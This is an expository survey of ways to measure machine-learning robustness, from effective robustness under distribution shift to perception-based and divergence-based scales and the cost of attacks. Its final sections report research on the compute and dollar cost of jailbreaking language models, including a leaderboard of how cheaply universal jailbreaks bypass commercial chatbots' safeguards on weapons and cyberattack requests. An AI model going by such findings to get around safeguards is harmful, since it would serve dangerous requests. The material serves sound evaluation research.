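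*Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) tested over 350 models on SQuAD and 15 other question sets. Most models, whatever their size or design, followed one trend between SQuAD scores and scores on the other sets, measured on the logit scale. Two training methods meant to increase robustness brought no noticeable gain. Models that saw no SQuAD examples, or only a few in the prompt, were clearly above the trend. The best model that saw examples only in the prompt scored more than ten points lower on SQuAD than the best fully trained model, but did about as well on the other question sets.

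Averages over many shifts can hide opposite results. In *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?*, Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) used 14 datasets covering question answering, judging whether a review is positive, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. They trained each kind of model on different amounts of data, drew a curve of shifted score against clean score, and compared the curves at equal clean scores rather than fitting a common line.

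Larger models had higher effective robustness on average for reviews, but not for the other two tasks. Even for reviews, larger models had lower effective robustness when they were trained on single sentences and tested on whole paragraphs, because size improved their clean scores but not their scores on paragraphs. A developer choosing a model for long reviews would therefore be wrong to rely on the average for all reviews.

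### The baseline depends on the training data

Effective robustness assumes that the clean test resembles the data each model was trained on. CLIP doesn't meet this assumption because it wasn't trained on ImageNet, so ImageNet is itself a shift for it. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned pictures, using ImageNetV2 as the shifted test. The YFCC models generally looked more robust when ImageNet was the clean test, but the ImageNet models mostly did when the clean test was drawn from YFCC. An unfamiliar clean test lowered a model's clean score, and therefore the shifted score that the line predicted for it, which made the model look more robust.

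Shi and colleagues' solution is to use both clean tests at once. If x and y are a model's scores on the two tests, the baseline becomes:

logit(β(x, y)) = w₁ × logit(x) + w₂ × logit(y) + b

This replaces the fitted line with a fitted plane. The fit's R² on a test of paintings, cartoons and other renditions rose from 0.216 to 0.982 for models trained on ImageNet, on LAION (another collection of captioned web pictures) or on both. The average effective robustness of the LAION models over four shifts fell from 6.0 points to zero.

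A plane has one more adjustable number than a line, so it will always fit the models used to draw it at least as well as a line would. More convincing evidence comes from the OpenCLIP models, publicly available CLIP models that Shi and colleagues left out of the fit. The average effective robustness of those trained on LAION fell from 22.6 points with the line to 1.3 with the plane. It was still 7.5 points on the paintings and cartoons, so the correction didn't remove every gain.

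CLIP's accuracy on sketches is just as real and useful as before, but the explanation changes, since its results under the shifts are roughly what one would expect from a model that does well on both clean tests. Fang and colleagues also traced the gains to the training data, but they counted those gains as robustness. Crabbé and colleagues acknowledge Shi and colleagues' result but keep ImageNet as the only clean test because they are studying shifts away from ImageNet. Either choice is defensible, but a figure for effective robustness means little unless the tester names the clean test.

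Shi and colleagues' method also requires knowing what each model trained on. OpenAI has not released CLIP's training data, so nobody can build a matching clean test for the models with the largest gains in the table. The same problem affects any commercial model whose developer keeps its training data private.

### When the trend fails

Miller and colleagues (2021) found very regular trends for many image tests. On CIFAR-10.2, a newer version of the CIFAR-10 test, a line fitted to the scores of 1,060 models had an R² of 0.997. But on slides of breast tissue from a new hospital, models with a clean score of 95% scored anywhere from about 50%, the level of guessing, to 95%. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread. A line fitted to such results would still give an expected score, but a model scoring 20 points above it would not be unusual.

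Other trends are clear but not straight. ImageNet-A consists of pictures that one ResNet-50 misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that models that scored below that network on ImageNet were close to guessing on ImageNet-A, while above that level each extra point on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) reports that trends stay curved on the probit scale when the data contain misleading cues. *Empirical Study on Optimizer Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) found that probit plots for several benchmarks were not necessarily linear.

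The trend can even reverse. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, trained more than 400 models on satellite pictures in which the region was a misleading cue to the label. They also corrupted each training label with probability 0.5. Among models that learned every training label, including the wrong ones, those with higher clean scores did worse under the shift. The usual upward trend returned without the wrong labels, and returned more weakly when the models did not fit all of them, for example because training stopped early.

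Sanyal and colleagues attribute the reversal to models memorising wrong labels. To memorise them, a model has to rely on details that are irrelevant to the task, so it makes errors when a shift changes those details. In a simple simulation with some wrong labels, more training data raised the clean score but lowered accuracy under the shift. Such heavy label noise is unusual, and in their experiments on coloured digits with low noise, accuracy under the shift still rose with the clean score. But if a tester did fit a downward line, it would set a lower standard for models with better clean scores. Such a model could then earn a positive score just by failing no more often than weaker models.

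Shi and colleagues suggest using their method only where the fit is good enough. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) similarly studies only shifts with a strong linear trend. This restriction seems right for an individual result, but it makes the measure less domain-general. Hospitals would get no figure for the tissue slides, where models with equal clean scores differ most and a robustness measure would be especially useful.

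### Too few reference models

Miller and colleagues' 2021 study used more than 3,000 trained models. Few domains have nearly that many, and a line fitted to five or six would be very uncertain.

A tester can make extra reference models with little computation. Miller and colleagues found that training on part of the data, or stopping training early, moved models along the CIFAR-10 trend but not off it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used this in part of their work, drawing a baseline from a single network tested at different stages of training. A tester can draw Liu and colleagues' curves using only the kinds of model being compared, each trained on several amounts of data.

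These methods mostly produce models with lower clean scores than the finished model. To judge a new model that is better than all its references, the tester has to extend the line beyond the data, and the sharp bend on ImageNet-A shows how inaccurate that can be. The methods also require training models, which an outside tester usually can't do with a commercial system.

### Is a 16-point gain the same everywhere?

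A 16-point gain on one shift is not generally equivalent to a 16-point gain on another. In the worked example, accuracy is 50% where 34% was expected, which removes about a quarter of the expected errors. Accuracy of 96% where 80% was expected is also a 16-point gain, but it removes four-fifths of the expected errors. If the expected accuracy is 90%, a 16-point gain is impossible.

The significance of a gain over the reference models also depends on the size of the expected loss. Fang and colleagues note that ImageNet models typically lose 12 points on ImageNetV2, while CLIP models lose 6. CLIP's gain is only 6 points, but it recovers half of the expected loss, whereas the 16-point gain in the worked example recovers 39% of an expected loss of 41 points. A 16-point gain on ImageNetV2 would usually put a model above its clean score.

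How much reference models scatter around the trend also depends on the test. Across Shi and colleagues' 37 ImageNet models, effective robustness measured with one clean test had a standard deviation of 0.56 points on ImageNetV2 and 4.48 points on ObjectNet, a test with unusual backgrounds and viewpoints. A five-point gain would therefore be very unusual on ImageNetV2 but fairly ordinary on ObjectNet.

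Gains in effective robustness are easier to achieve on some kinds of shift than on others. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested 55 models that were pre-trained on other data and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. None had an effective robustness above 1.8 points on ImageNetV2, but some gained substantially on sketches. In further tests, pre-trained models gained when the shift introduced something new, such as upside-down pictures, but gained almost nothing when it only broke a misleading correlation in the training data, such as a tint that had accompanied certain labels. A high average over several shifts may therefore mean only that the tester included many shifts that introduce something new.

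The share of the expected loss that a model recovers is easier to compare than raw points, and a tester could calculate it for F1 scores as well as accuracy:

share recovered = (score under the shift − expected score) ÷ (clean score − expected score)

Measuring the share of the expected loss that a model recovers assumes that a perfectly robust model would score as well on the shifted test as on the clean one, which is plausible where people do about equally well on both. The share becomes unstable when the expected loss is small, and it still depends on the choice of reference models. It also can't show whether two shifts were equally severe. Recovering half the loss from a new newspaper's style may be much easier than recovering half the loss from a new hospital's scanner.

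## Can the size of a change be put on one scale for all kinds of data?

Comparing domains also requires a common scale for the size of a change. Researchers have tried measuring changes against the gap between examples with different labels, what people perceive, and how far a whole population of inputs would have to shift before performance fell to a set level.

### The gap between classes

A change of 0.1 is large if the nearest cat and dog pictures are 0.2 apart, and small if they are 10 apart. A tester can therefore divide the perturbation budget by the gap between classes. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) call data r-separated if any two examples with different labels are at least 2r apart. They prove that some classifier can then label every example correctly, even after changes of size r.

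In the proof, an attacker moves an example by less than r. Every member of another class was at least 2r from the example, so it is still more than r from the moved version, while the original is less than r away. A classifier that picks the class with the nearest member will still be right. Half the gap is therefore a natural unit, because any failure on a smaller change comes from the model and not from a conflict in the data.

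Yang and colleagues measured the gaps in four image datasets, using ℓ∞ distance and brightness values from 0 to 1. The last column below shows each budget divided by half the gap.

| Dataset | Usual budget | Smallest gap between classes | Budget ÷ half the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.27 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.29 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.66 |
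| Restricted ImageNet (some ImageNet classes) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.06 |

The MNIST budget is three times the CIFAR-10 budget but takes up about the same share of the gap. SVHN has the same budget as CIFAR-10, but that budget takes up more than twice as large a share of the gap on SVHN, so the SVHN test is harsher on this scale.

Siedel, Vock and colleagues (2022), in *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness*, turned the gap into a metric. They add random noise of up to half the gap and calculate:

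MSCR = (accuracy under noise − clean score) ÷ clean score

The metric is the accuracy ratio minus one. A value of −0.1 means that the classifier's accuracy fell by a tenth of its clean value under noise that a perfect classifier could have withstood. For CIFAR-10, half the gap is 27 of 255 brightness steps, more than three times the usual attack budget. Siedel and colleagues offer the metric for comparing classifiers on one dataset, and there are good reasons not to use it more broadly.

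One problem is that the gap is the smallest distance between examples with different labels, so a single bad pair can set it. SVHN contains a picture that appears twice with different labels, which makes its true gap zero. Yang and colleagues got 0.094 by removing three of its 73,257 examples. Adding data can shrink the gap but never widen it, so a large dataset will tend to have a smaller gap than a small one from the same source. Outside images, the gap often vanishes. *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (2021) found nearly identical examples with different labels in five of 13 datasets, mostly ones with features reduced to yes-or-no values. In the worst case, opening even a tiny gap meant discarding 32% of the examples. In text, two sentences with opposite labels may differ by one character, which is already the smallest possible edit.

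The ratio also still depends on which distance formula the tester uses. Dividing by the gap only cancels the units, so that brightness can run from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 255 without changing the result. Suppose the two closest CIFAR-10-sized pictures with different labels differ by 0.2 in each of their 3,072 values. Changing a single value by 0.1 covers half of the gap in ℓ∞, but less than 1% of it in ℓ2, where the gap is about 11. A wide gap also doesn't show that the distance suits the task. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) describes data as misaligned when an example lies closer to another class than to its own, which can happen even when the classes never touch.

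Half of MNIST's gap is 0.37, so the theorem implies that a classifier could safely ignore any change of 0.3. But when Tramèr and colleagues made changes of that size by hand, they altered the digit people saw in about a quarter of pictures. The gap between the examples in the dataset was wider than the range of harmless changes.

### What people can see

If people decide when a digit has changed, they could also supply the scale. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, start from the rule that a change which doesn't affect a person's decision shouldn't affect the system's either. They avoid using the settings of the image-editing software, because the same increase in brightness can hide a car in a bright picture and reveal one in a dark picture. They use a formula called Visual Information Fidelity (VIF), which estimates how much of the original's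 visual information survives:

visual change = 1 − VIF

The visual change counts as 0 if people can't notice the alteration or if it improves the picture. About 2,000 people looked for cars in pictures altered in eight ways. The results for frost led to a requirement that a system's accuracy should not fall at any visual change up to 0.84.

Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, extended this to 14 corruptions and 7,718 participants, who saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose among 16 categories. They plot accuracy against visual change from 0 to 1, once for people and once for a model, and calculate:

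human-relative index = 1 − (average human lead ÷ average human score)

People's lead counts as zero wherever the model is ahead. If people average 70% over the whole range and lead a model by an average of 14 points, the index is 0.80. A separate index measures how far the model beats people, so an advantage on mild corruption can't offset a deficit on severe corruption. None of the tested models matched people over the whole range in both accuracy and consistency.

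The human-relative index is not defined in terms of pixels, so in principle a tester could calculate one for speech, using listeners instead of viewers. The image and speech indexes would be on a common scale only if a visual change of 0.5 were as severe as a change at the midpoint of the sound scale, and nobody has established that. The index also depends on the conditions of the human test. If people had longer to look at each image, they would probably do better, which would lower every model's index.

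VIF also handles fewer kinds of change than human vision does. It suits noise, blur and changes of colour, but Shen and colleagues say that rotation and other geometric changes need a different formula. They found that several types of noise affected people about equally but affected networks differently. Perceived size is therefore a reasonable standard for what a model ought to withstand, but a weaker guide to how much the change will affect its performance.

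### What people can hear

*Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2024) uses perceived quality in a score for speech recognition. Its 114 scenarios include street noise, echo, altered speed and pitch, accents, synthetic voices, dinner parties recorded from across the room, and deliberate attacks.

The basic measure is the word error rate, the number of words a speech recogniser substitutes, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. If a recogniser makes one error per ten words on clean speech and three with an echo, its word error rate degradation is 20 percentage points. The rate can exceed 100% because added words count as errors. Nvidia's Canary model degraded by 205 percentage points on accented Spanish.

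Averaging raw degradation would treat an error on a barely altered recording like an error on a nearly inaudible one. Shah and colleagues therefore divide by an estimate of how much worse the recording sounds. The published figures correspond to:

normalised degradation ≈ 100 × degradation ÷ quality-loss score

The quality-loss score comes from two programs, DNSMOS and PESQ, which predict how people would rate a recording. Shah and colleagues rescale the predictions to have an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 25. The method follows Hendrycks and Dietterich's, which divides a model's errors by AlexNet's, but it uses predicted human ratings instead of a reference model.

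Normalising hardly changes the ranking of the English models. The table covers the seven leading models with published figures for every set of recordings. The figures are averages over nine categories of change, excluding attacks.

| Speech recogniser | Average degradation (points) | Average after normalising |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper large | 9.3 | 13.0 |
| Whisper medium | 11.1 | 15.4 |
| Canary | 12.7 | 17.5 |
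| Wav2Vec 2.0 large, self-trained | 23.1 | 33.5 |
| HuBERT XL | 23.1 | 33.5 |
| Whisper base | 23.9 | 33.6 |
| Wav2Vec 2.0 large | 28.6 | 42.4 |

This is to be expected, because normalising only changes how much each scenario counts. It can reorder two models only if they have different weaknesses, and it does reorder two in Spanish. Across the six categories with both raw and normalised figures, a Spanish version of Wav2Vec degrades slightly less than a multilingual model called MMS before normalising (18.8 points against 19.7), but more afterwards (41 against 31). Normalising more than triples the figures for errors caused by echoes, which the Wav2Vec model handles poorly. MMS's figure for white noise drops suspiciously far, from 37.1 to 9.3, but the two models would still swap places if it had changed in line with the others.

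The divisors are too uncertain to serve as a scale for other domains. The two quality programs give synthetic speech very different scores, 15.7 with DNSMOS and 83.4 with PESQ. A degradation of 10 points would become 64 with DNSMOS and 12 with PESQ. The zero point is also arbitrary. If two scenarios score 25 and 75, errors on the milder one count three times as much. If Shah and colleagues had set the average at 100 instead of 50, the scores would be 75 and 125, and those errors would count only 1.7 times as much. The average also depends on which scenarios are in the benchmark.

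Sound quality also doesn't measure difficulty, since an accent can be hard to follow even in a perfect recording. To isolate the effect of accents, Shah and colleagues kept only accented recordings that DNSMOS rated highly. These recordings were bound to get a low quality-loss score, so normalising roughly triples the errors on them. Shah and colleagues don't normalise the results of attacks, because an attacker makes different noise for each model, which would give each model its own divisor.

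A further problem is that Speech Robust Bench alters public recordings. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues, 2026) shows that high-scoring recognisers can fit such recordings too closely. When the researchers silenced a spoken number, some models still transcribed it correctly. For several models, this kind of behaviour persisted after the researchers added noise or echo. Such a model would look robust partly because it had fitted the test recordings, even if the noise were measured carefully.

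### Data that nobody looks at or listens to

It is unclear what could replace perception as a way to judge the size of a change in a table of loans or a log of network traffic. An analyst can read that the longest gap between packets grew from 40 to 60 milliseconds, but has no sense of how big a change that is. If asked to rate the change, the analyst would probably judge whether the record was plausible. That check is useful, but it doesn't measure size, because a record can change a lot and still be plausible.

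Measurement error is a better candidate for some columns. If a blood test varies by 3% when a laboratory repeats it, a change of 6% is twice the ordinary error. A tester could express camera or microphone noise the same way. But a job title has no measurement error in this sense, and an attacker has no reason to keep changes near the ordinary error.

Human tolerance also stops being a good standard when people don't do the task. Hu and colleagues justify their rule by noting that machine vision often takes over human work, such as driving. But people don't check a million card payments a day by eye, so a fraud detector has no human performance to match.

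### How far the population has to shift

Another approach is to leave every input as it is and ask how the mix of inputs would have to change. The usual measure of such a change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(Q‖P) = sum over groups of q × ln(q ÷ p)

Here p is a group's share of the original population P, and q is its share of the new population Q. The divergence is zero if every group has the same share in both populations. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

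Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, define a system's stability as the smallest divergence that worsens its performance to a level the tester chooses. They argue that engineers can more easily say how much loss they would tolerate than how large a shift to expect. In one of their examples, two models trained on data from 2015 to predict people's use of healthcare did almost equally well on other data from that year, but their performance differed dramatically in later years, which no one could have predicted from their average scores in 2015.

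Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of cases in a group that makes up four fifths of the population, and on 50% of the rest. A tester wants to know how far the population must shift for accuracy to fall to 70%.

- The original accuracy is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%.
- Accuracy reaches 70%, halfway between 90% and 50%, when the two groups have equal shares.
- The divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.8) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.2) ≈ 0.22 nats.

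Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2021), in *The s-value*, convert the divergence into a number between 0 and 1:

s = exp(−D), for the smallest shift that brings the chosen quantity to zero

If the quantity is accuracy minus 70%, the classifier's s-value is exp(−0.22), or 0.80. A value near 1 means a small shift is enough. Gupta and Rothenhäusler designed the s-value for statistical findings, to show how easily a shift could reverse an estimated effect. They suggest treating values above 0.6 as a warning, but say the threshold should depend on the shifts one expects.

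This calculation doesn't involve pixels or words. If a spam filter had the same two accuracies but its hard group made up only 5% of messages, lowering its accuracy to 70% would take a shift of 0.83 nats. The tester could then say that the filter needs a larger shift than the first classifier, even if the first classifier sorts X-rays. Of the scales considered here, this one is the closest to domain-general.

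### The answer depends on which groups the tester recorded

The figure of 0.22 nats assumes that the tester recorded two groups. In the next table, the classifier and its 82% accuracy are the same, and only the tester's records differ.

| What the tester recorded | Smallest shift to 70% accuracy | s-value |
|---|---|---|
| No groups | impossible | 0 |
| Two groups, with accuracies of 90% and 50% | 0.22 nats | 0.80 |
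| Three groups, after splitting the easy one into halves with accuracies of 100% and 80% | 0.19 nats | 0.82 |
| Whether each single case was right or wrong | 0.04 nats | 0.96 |

With no groups, there are no shares to change and the classifier looks perfectly stable. If each case has its own record, the search can collect the classifier's mistakes, and a tiny shift is enough. Finer records never make a system look more stable, because they give the search more ways to find hard cases. A hospital that records every patient's age, ward and scanner could make its model look more fragile than that of a company that keeps only dates, even if both are equally reliable.

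Gupta and Rothenhäusler offer a version of the s-value in which only a named variable, such as age, may shift, while everything else keeps its usual relation to that variable. This makes the choice of groups explicit, but it also assumes that accuracy within each group stays the same, which may not be true in a new hospital. To compare an X-ray model with a spam filter, a tester would have to show that the recorded groups were equally informative in both domains, and there is no accepted way to do that.

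### Kinds of input that nobody has seen

The measure fails when a shift introduces a kind of data that the original data lack. If the original data contain no pictures from a certain scanner, then p is zero for that scanner, and the divergence becomes infinite as soon as one such picture arrives, whether the new pictures are useless or almost identical to the old ones. The search for the smallest shift therefore excludes these pictures and can only change the mix of data the tester already has. In the worked example, no mixture can push accuracy below 50%, although a new scanner might push it to 30%.

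Namkoong and colleagues call this the divergence's main limitation but expect it to matter little in practice. They study the distribution of a loss, such as the delay in a queue, and it is often natural to assume that losses can take any value over a long range. That assumption seems reasonable for queues but is less convincing for a classifier, whose errors on unfamiliar inputs can't be inferred from a smooth curve. They also prove that stability becomes harder to estimate as the chosen loss grows, because it then depends on rare, very bad cases.

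Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, allow inputs to move as well as change their shares. In simplified form, the cost of a shift is:

θ₁ × squared ℓ2 distance moved + θ₂ × cost of changing the shares

The tester chooses the weights θ₁ and θ₂, and the measure is the lowest total cost that raises the model's error to a set level. An infinite θ₁ forbids movement, which gives the kind of measure that Gupta and Rothenhäusler use. If θ₂ is infinite instead, the shares can't change, and the cost of making the classifier fail on one input is proportional to the square of its smallest harmful perturbation. With finite weights, the search can reach inputs that nobody has recorded, but this brings back ℓ2 distance and its difficulties with text and tables.

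The choice of weights can change which model ranks as most stable. Blanchet and colleagues trained small networks to predict whether Californians earned more than $50,000. Adversarial training gave the most stable network when moving inputs had a low weight. When changing the shares had a low weight, the best method was one that emphasizes examples the network predicts poorly. They saw the same pattern with data on public health insurance and on deaths from COVID-19 in Brazil. This helps developers see which kind of shift to prepare for, but it hinders comparison between domains, because θ₁ sets how much distance counts relative to divergence, and a tester would have to choose a new value for pixels, for euros and for sound pressure.

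## Can robustness be measured by what it costs to break a model?

Changes to pixels, euros and sound pressure cannot be measured on a common distance scale, but attacks that make such changes all use computation, money, queries or somebody's time. A tester can therefore measure how much of these resources an attacker needs to make the system fail, rather than how far the input moved. A tester can do this even for games.

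Computer security has long measured a system's robustness by its work factor, the computational effort an attacker needs to breach it. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to language models. It gives the example of asking two models for a defamatory article, where one complies on the first attempt and the other on the tenth. A test that allows ten attempts gives both models an attack success rate of 100%, although the second takes ten times as much effort to break.

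### Counting operations

Ehghaghi and colleagues count floating-point operations, the individual sums a computer performs. A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and running the model takes roughly:

operations ≈ 2 × number of parameters × number of tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. The total covers the model under attack, any other model the attacker uses, and a model that judges whether the attack worked. Unlike time, the number of operations doesn't depend on the computer's speed. Ehghaghi and colleagues plot the success rate against the number of operations used and find how many it takes to reach 50%. The table gives that number, in trillions, for three attacks, each limited to ten queries.

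| Model | Heaviest attack | Middle attack | Lightest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | never reached 50% | 31.3 | 21.2 |
| The same, with extra safety training | 189.0 | 44.8 | 24.5 |

The cost of breaking the model rises 20-fold between the two Qwen2.5 models for the heaviest attack, but less than threefold for the other two. An attacker who can choose will use the cheapest attack, so the 20-fold increase offers little protection. The extra safety training made Qwen3 easier to break with the heaviest attack and somewhat harder to break with the other two, raising the cost of the cheapest attack by about 16%.

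Much of the 20-fold increase probably reflects the larger model's size rather than greater resistance to attack. The larger Qwen2.5 model is about 15 times the size of the smaller one, so each pass through it takes about 15 times as many operations. Even if the two were equally easy to fool, the larger one would look up to 15 times more robust on this scale. The compute needed for the lightest attack rises less, perhaps because the judging model, which stays the same, accounts for more of the total.

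### Attack computation as a share of training computation

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) removes the effect of model size by dividing the attacker's computation by the computation used for pretraining, the model's initial training on a large body of text. The experiments covered Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion.

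Six of the seven tasks have two possible answers. The model decides whether an email is spam, whether a film review is positive, which of two conversations is more helpful, which is more harmless, whether two passwords match, or which of two words is longer. The seventh task, which only Qwen2.5 models did, is to refuse harmful requests. An attack succeeds if the model handled the input correctly before the attack and wrongly afterwards.

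Pretraining takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. If an attack runs T tokens through the model, its share is:

(2 × N × T) ÷ (6 × N × D) = T ÷ (3 × D)

The number of parameters cancels when attack compute is divided by training compute. Some attacks also run the model backwards, which changes the constant, but the number of parameters still cancels. All Pythia models trained on the same 300 billion tokens, so a given number of attempts uses the same share of training compute at every model size. A share of one millionth corresponds to 900,000 tokens.

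The cancelling works only within a family of models trained on the same data. Howe and colleagues estimate that most Qwen2.5 models were trained on about 10.5 trillion tokens, 35 times as many as Pythia. If a Qwen2.5 model and a Pythia model took the same number of attempts to fool, the Qwen2.5 model would look 35 times less robust.

Size alone didn't reliably protect the models. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it did better against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million, and on word lengths size made no apparent difference. The effect of the attacker's spending was much more regular, and roughly followed:

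p ÷ (1 − p) = constant × (attack computation)ᵃ

Here p is the success rate and a says how quickly extra computation pays off.

To compare model sizes, Howe and colleagues set the strength of their main attack separately for each task, because success rates near 0% or 100% would have hidden the differences between models. The attack ran for ten rounds on spam, film reviews and passwords, and for two on the other two-answer tasks. This is sensible for comparing models within a task, but a 40% success rate on spam then represents five times as many rounds as a 40% success rate on helpfulness. Curves of success against computation are better for comparing tasks.

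Even those curves don't allow a fair comparison between tasks. Before any attack, no model reached 75% on helpfulness or harmlessness, where guessing would give about 50%. Many of the correct answers were probably close calls, which are easy to overturn.

### What a slope below 1 means

Howe and colleagues also trained models on adversarial examples and measured the computation this took, including finding the examples. Before this training, an attack using 0.0001% of pretraining computation succeeded about half the time against Pythia models trained to classify spam. After adversarial training that used 0.001% of pretraining computation, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time.

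They then estimated how much computation an attacker needs to succeed on 2% of inputs, or one in 50. Plotted on logarithmic axes, the results for each model size lie near a straight line:

attack computation = constant × (defence computation)ᵐ

The slope m was below 1 for every size of Pythia model on the spam task, which means that the computation needed for an attack grew proportionally more slowly than the computation spent on defensive training. If m were 0.5, a hundredfold increase in defensive training would only force the attacker to use ten times as much computation. If both sides double their computation, the attack's success rate rises above 2%. The slope was even lower when the attack differed from the one used in training.

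A slope below 1 compares rates of growth, so it doesn't show which side spends more. The developer does defensive training only once, whereas the attacker's spending is measured per input.

Larger models needed more computation, though fewer examples, to reach the same robustness. Their lines also moved towards the region where attacking takes more computation than defending, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders could gain the advantage if this continued. But some of the movement occurs only because each round takes more computation on a larger model. If m is 0.5 and a model 100 times larger needs exactly the same number of training rounds and attack rounds, both sides use 100 times as much computation. At equal defence computation, the larger model then takes ten times as much computation to attack, so its line is higher even though it is no harder to fool. To support the suggestion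 that defenders could gain the advantage, the lines would also have to rise when computation is measured as a share of pretraining computation.

The comparison also depends on the 2% threshold, because models that tie there can differ at a higher one. Suppose two models each cost one unit to break at 2%, with a equal to 1 for the first and 2 for the second. Reaching 50% then costs 49 units for the first and 7 for the second.

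### The choice of denominator

Dividing by training computation can reverse a comparison, as it does for two invented models.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Operations to train | 10²¹ | 10²⁴ |
| Operations to break | 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁷ |
| Ratio | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁷ |

X has the higher ratio, but Y takes 100 times more computation to break. An attacker limited to 10¹⁶ operations can break X but not Y, so a bank choosing between them should compare the total computation needed to break each one. The ratio is useful to researchers who ask, as FAR.AI does, whether robustness is keeping up with the growth of AI systems. It isn't keeping up in this example, because training computation grew a thousandfold from X to Y while the computation needed for an attack grew only a hundredfold.

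*TRACE* (2026) divides by something else, the cost of breaking the same model without its defence:

defence index = cost per success with the defence ÷ cost per success without it

If an attack uses ten queries and works half the time, each success takes 20 queries on average. If a defence cuts the success rate to 5%, each success takes 200, and the index, which is the ratio of the two, is 10. A ratio has no units, so a tester could calculate the index in any domain, whether effort is measured in queries, dollars or hours. However, the index measures how much the defence helps, not how hard the defended system is to break. A defence that raises the cost of an attack from $1 to $10 scores better than one that raises it from $1,000 to $5,000.

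The ratio of attack computation to training computation may mean little when compared across domains. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* reports that researchers trained an adversary to beat the Go program KataGo with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. A ratio near 0.14 is about 140,000 times the one-millionth that was enough to fool undefended Pythia spam filters half the time. But the Go figure covers an adversary that could beat KataGo repeatedly, while the spam figure covers an attack on one email, so the gap doesn't show that KataGo is 140,000 times more robust. Spread over a million games, the computation used to train the Go adversary falls to 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ of KataGo's training computation per game, which is below the spam figure.

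### Putting prices on changes

Money can combine resources that operations can't, such as a tester's salary and the rent on a computer. *GAUGE* (2026), a framework for measuring the security of encryption, writes the price of an attack as:

price = sum over resources of (unit price × amount used)

The unit prices assigned to an attacker's resources can decide which system ranks as more secure. One of the framework's examples measures security in bits, where each extra bit doubles the attacker's effort. The encryption scheme AES-192 has 192 bits of security whatever memory costs, while ML-KEM-768 has 186 bits plus 132.18 times the price of memory. ML-KEM-768 is therefore weaker if memory is free and stronger once the price of memory passes about 0.045 on the framework's scale. If cryptographers have to state their prices before ranking two encryption schemes, comparing a speech recogniser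 with a Go program needs at least as much care.

Pricing the changes an attacker makes is especially useful for tabular data. He et al. score attacks on tables by how noticeable the altered rows are, which can be a poor guide to what the changes cost. On a loan application, a false job title may stand out but costs nothing to type, while a slightly larger bank balance looks ordinary but requires the applicant to get more money.

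*Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (2026) measures the minimum evasion cost, which is the lowest total cost of the changes that get a phishing attempt past a detector. The median was 2 units for both logistic regression and a random forest, two quite different kinds of detector. More accurate detectors didn't have a higher median cost, because the same low-cost changes worked against all of them.

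The paper also tests how much its conclusions depend on the assumed prices. Randomly varying each price by up to 20% made little difference to its measure of how concentrated the attacks were, which stayed at 0.88 ± 0.02. But where a few cheap changes dominate, the minimum cost rises and falls with the price of the cheapest one, so a tester who doubled that price could roughly double the score. Comparing detectors that share a price list therefore seems safer than comparing a phishing detector with a credit model whose tester used a different list.

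The cost of an attack is also more informative when compared with what the attacker stands to gain. If evading a fraud detector costs $50, a thief has no reason to try for a $30 gain, but the cost won't deter him if he can gain $5,000. The difference between gain and cost can be expressed in dollars for any kind of data. Ehghaghi and colleagues likewise argue that a weakness matters in practice only if exploiting it is worth the expense. The argument is weaker for saboteurs, who may be willing to lose money.

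### The price of breaking a chatbot

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) estimates the dollar cost of breaking commercial language models. The FAR.AI team looked for universal jailbreaks, inputs that bypass a model's safeguards for a whole class of requests. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five areas, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. In July 2026 they tried the same 1,000 randomly assembled candidate jailbreaks on each model.

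| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | at least $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | at least $14,000 |

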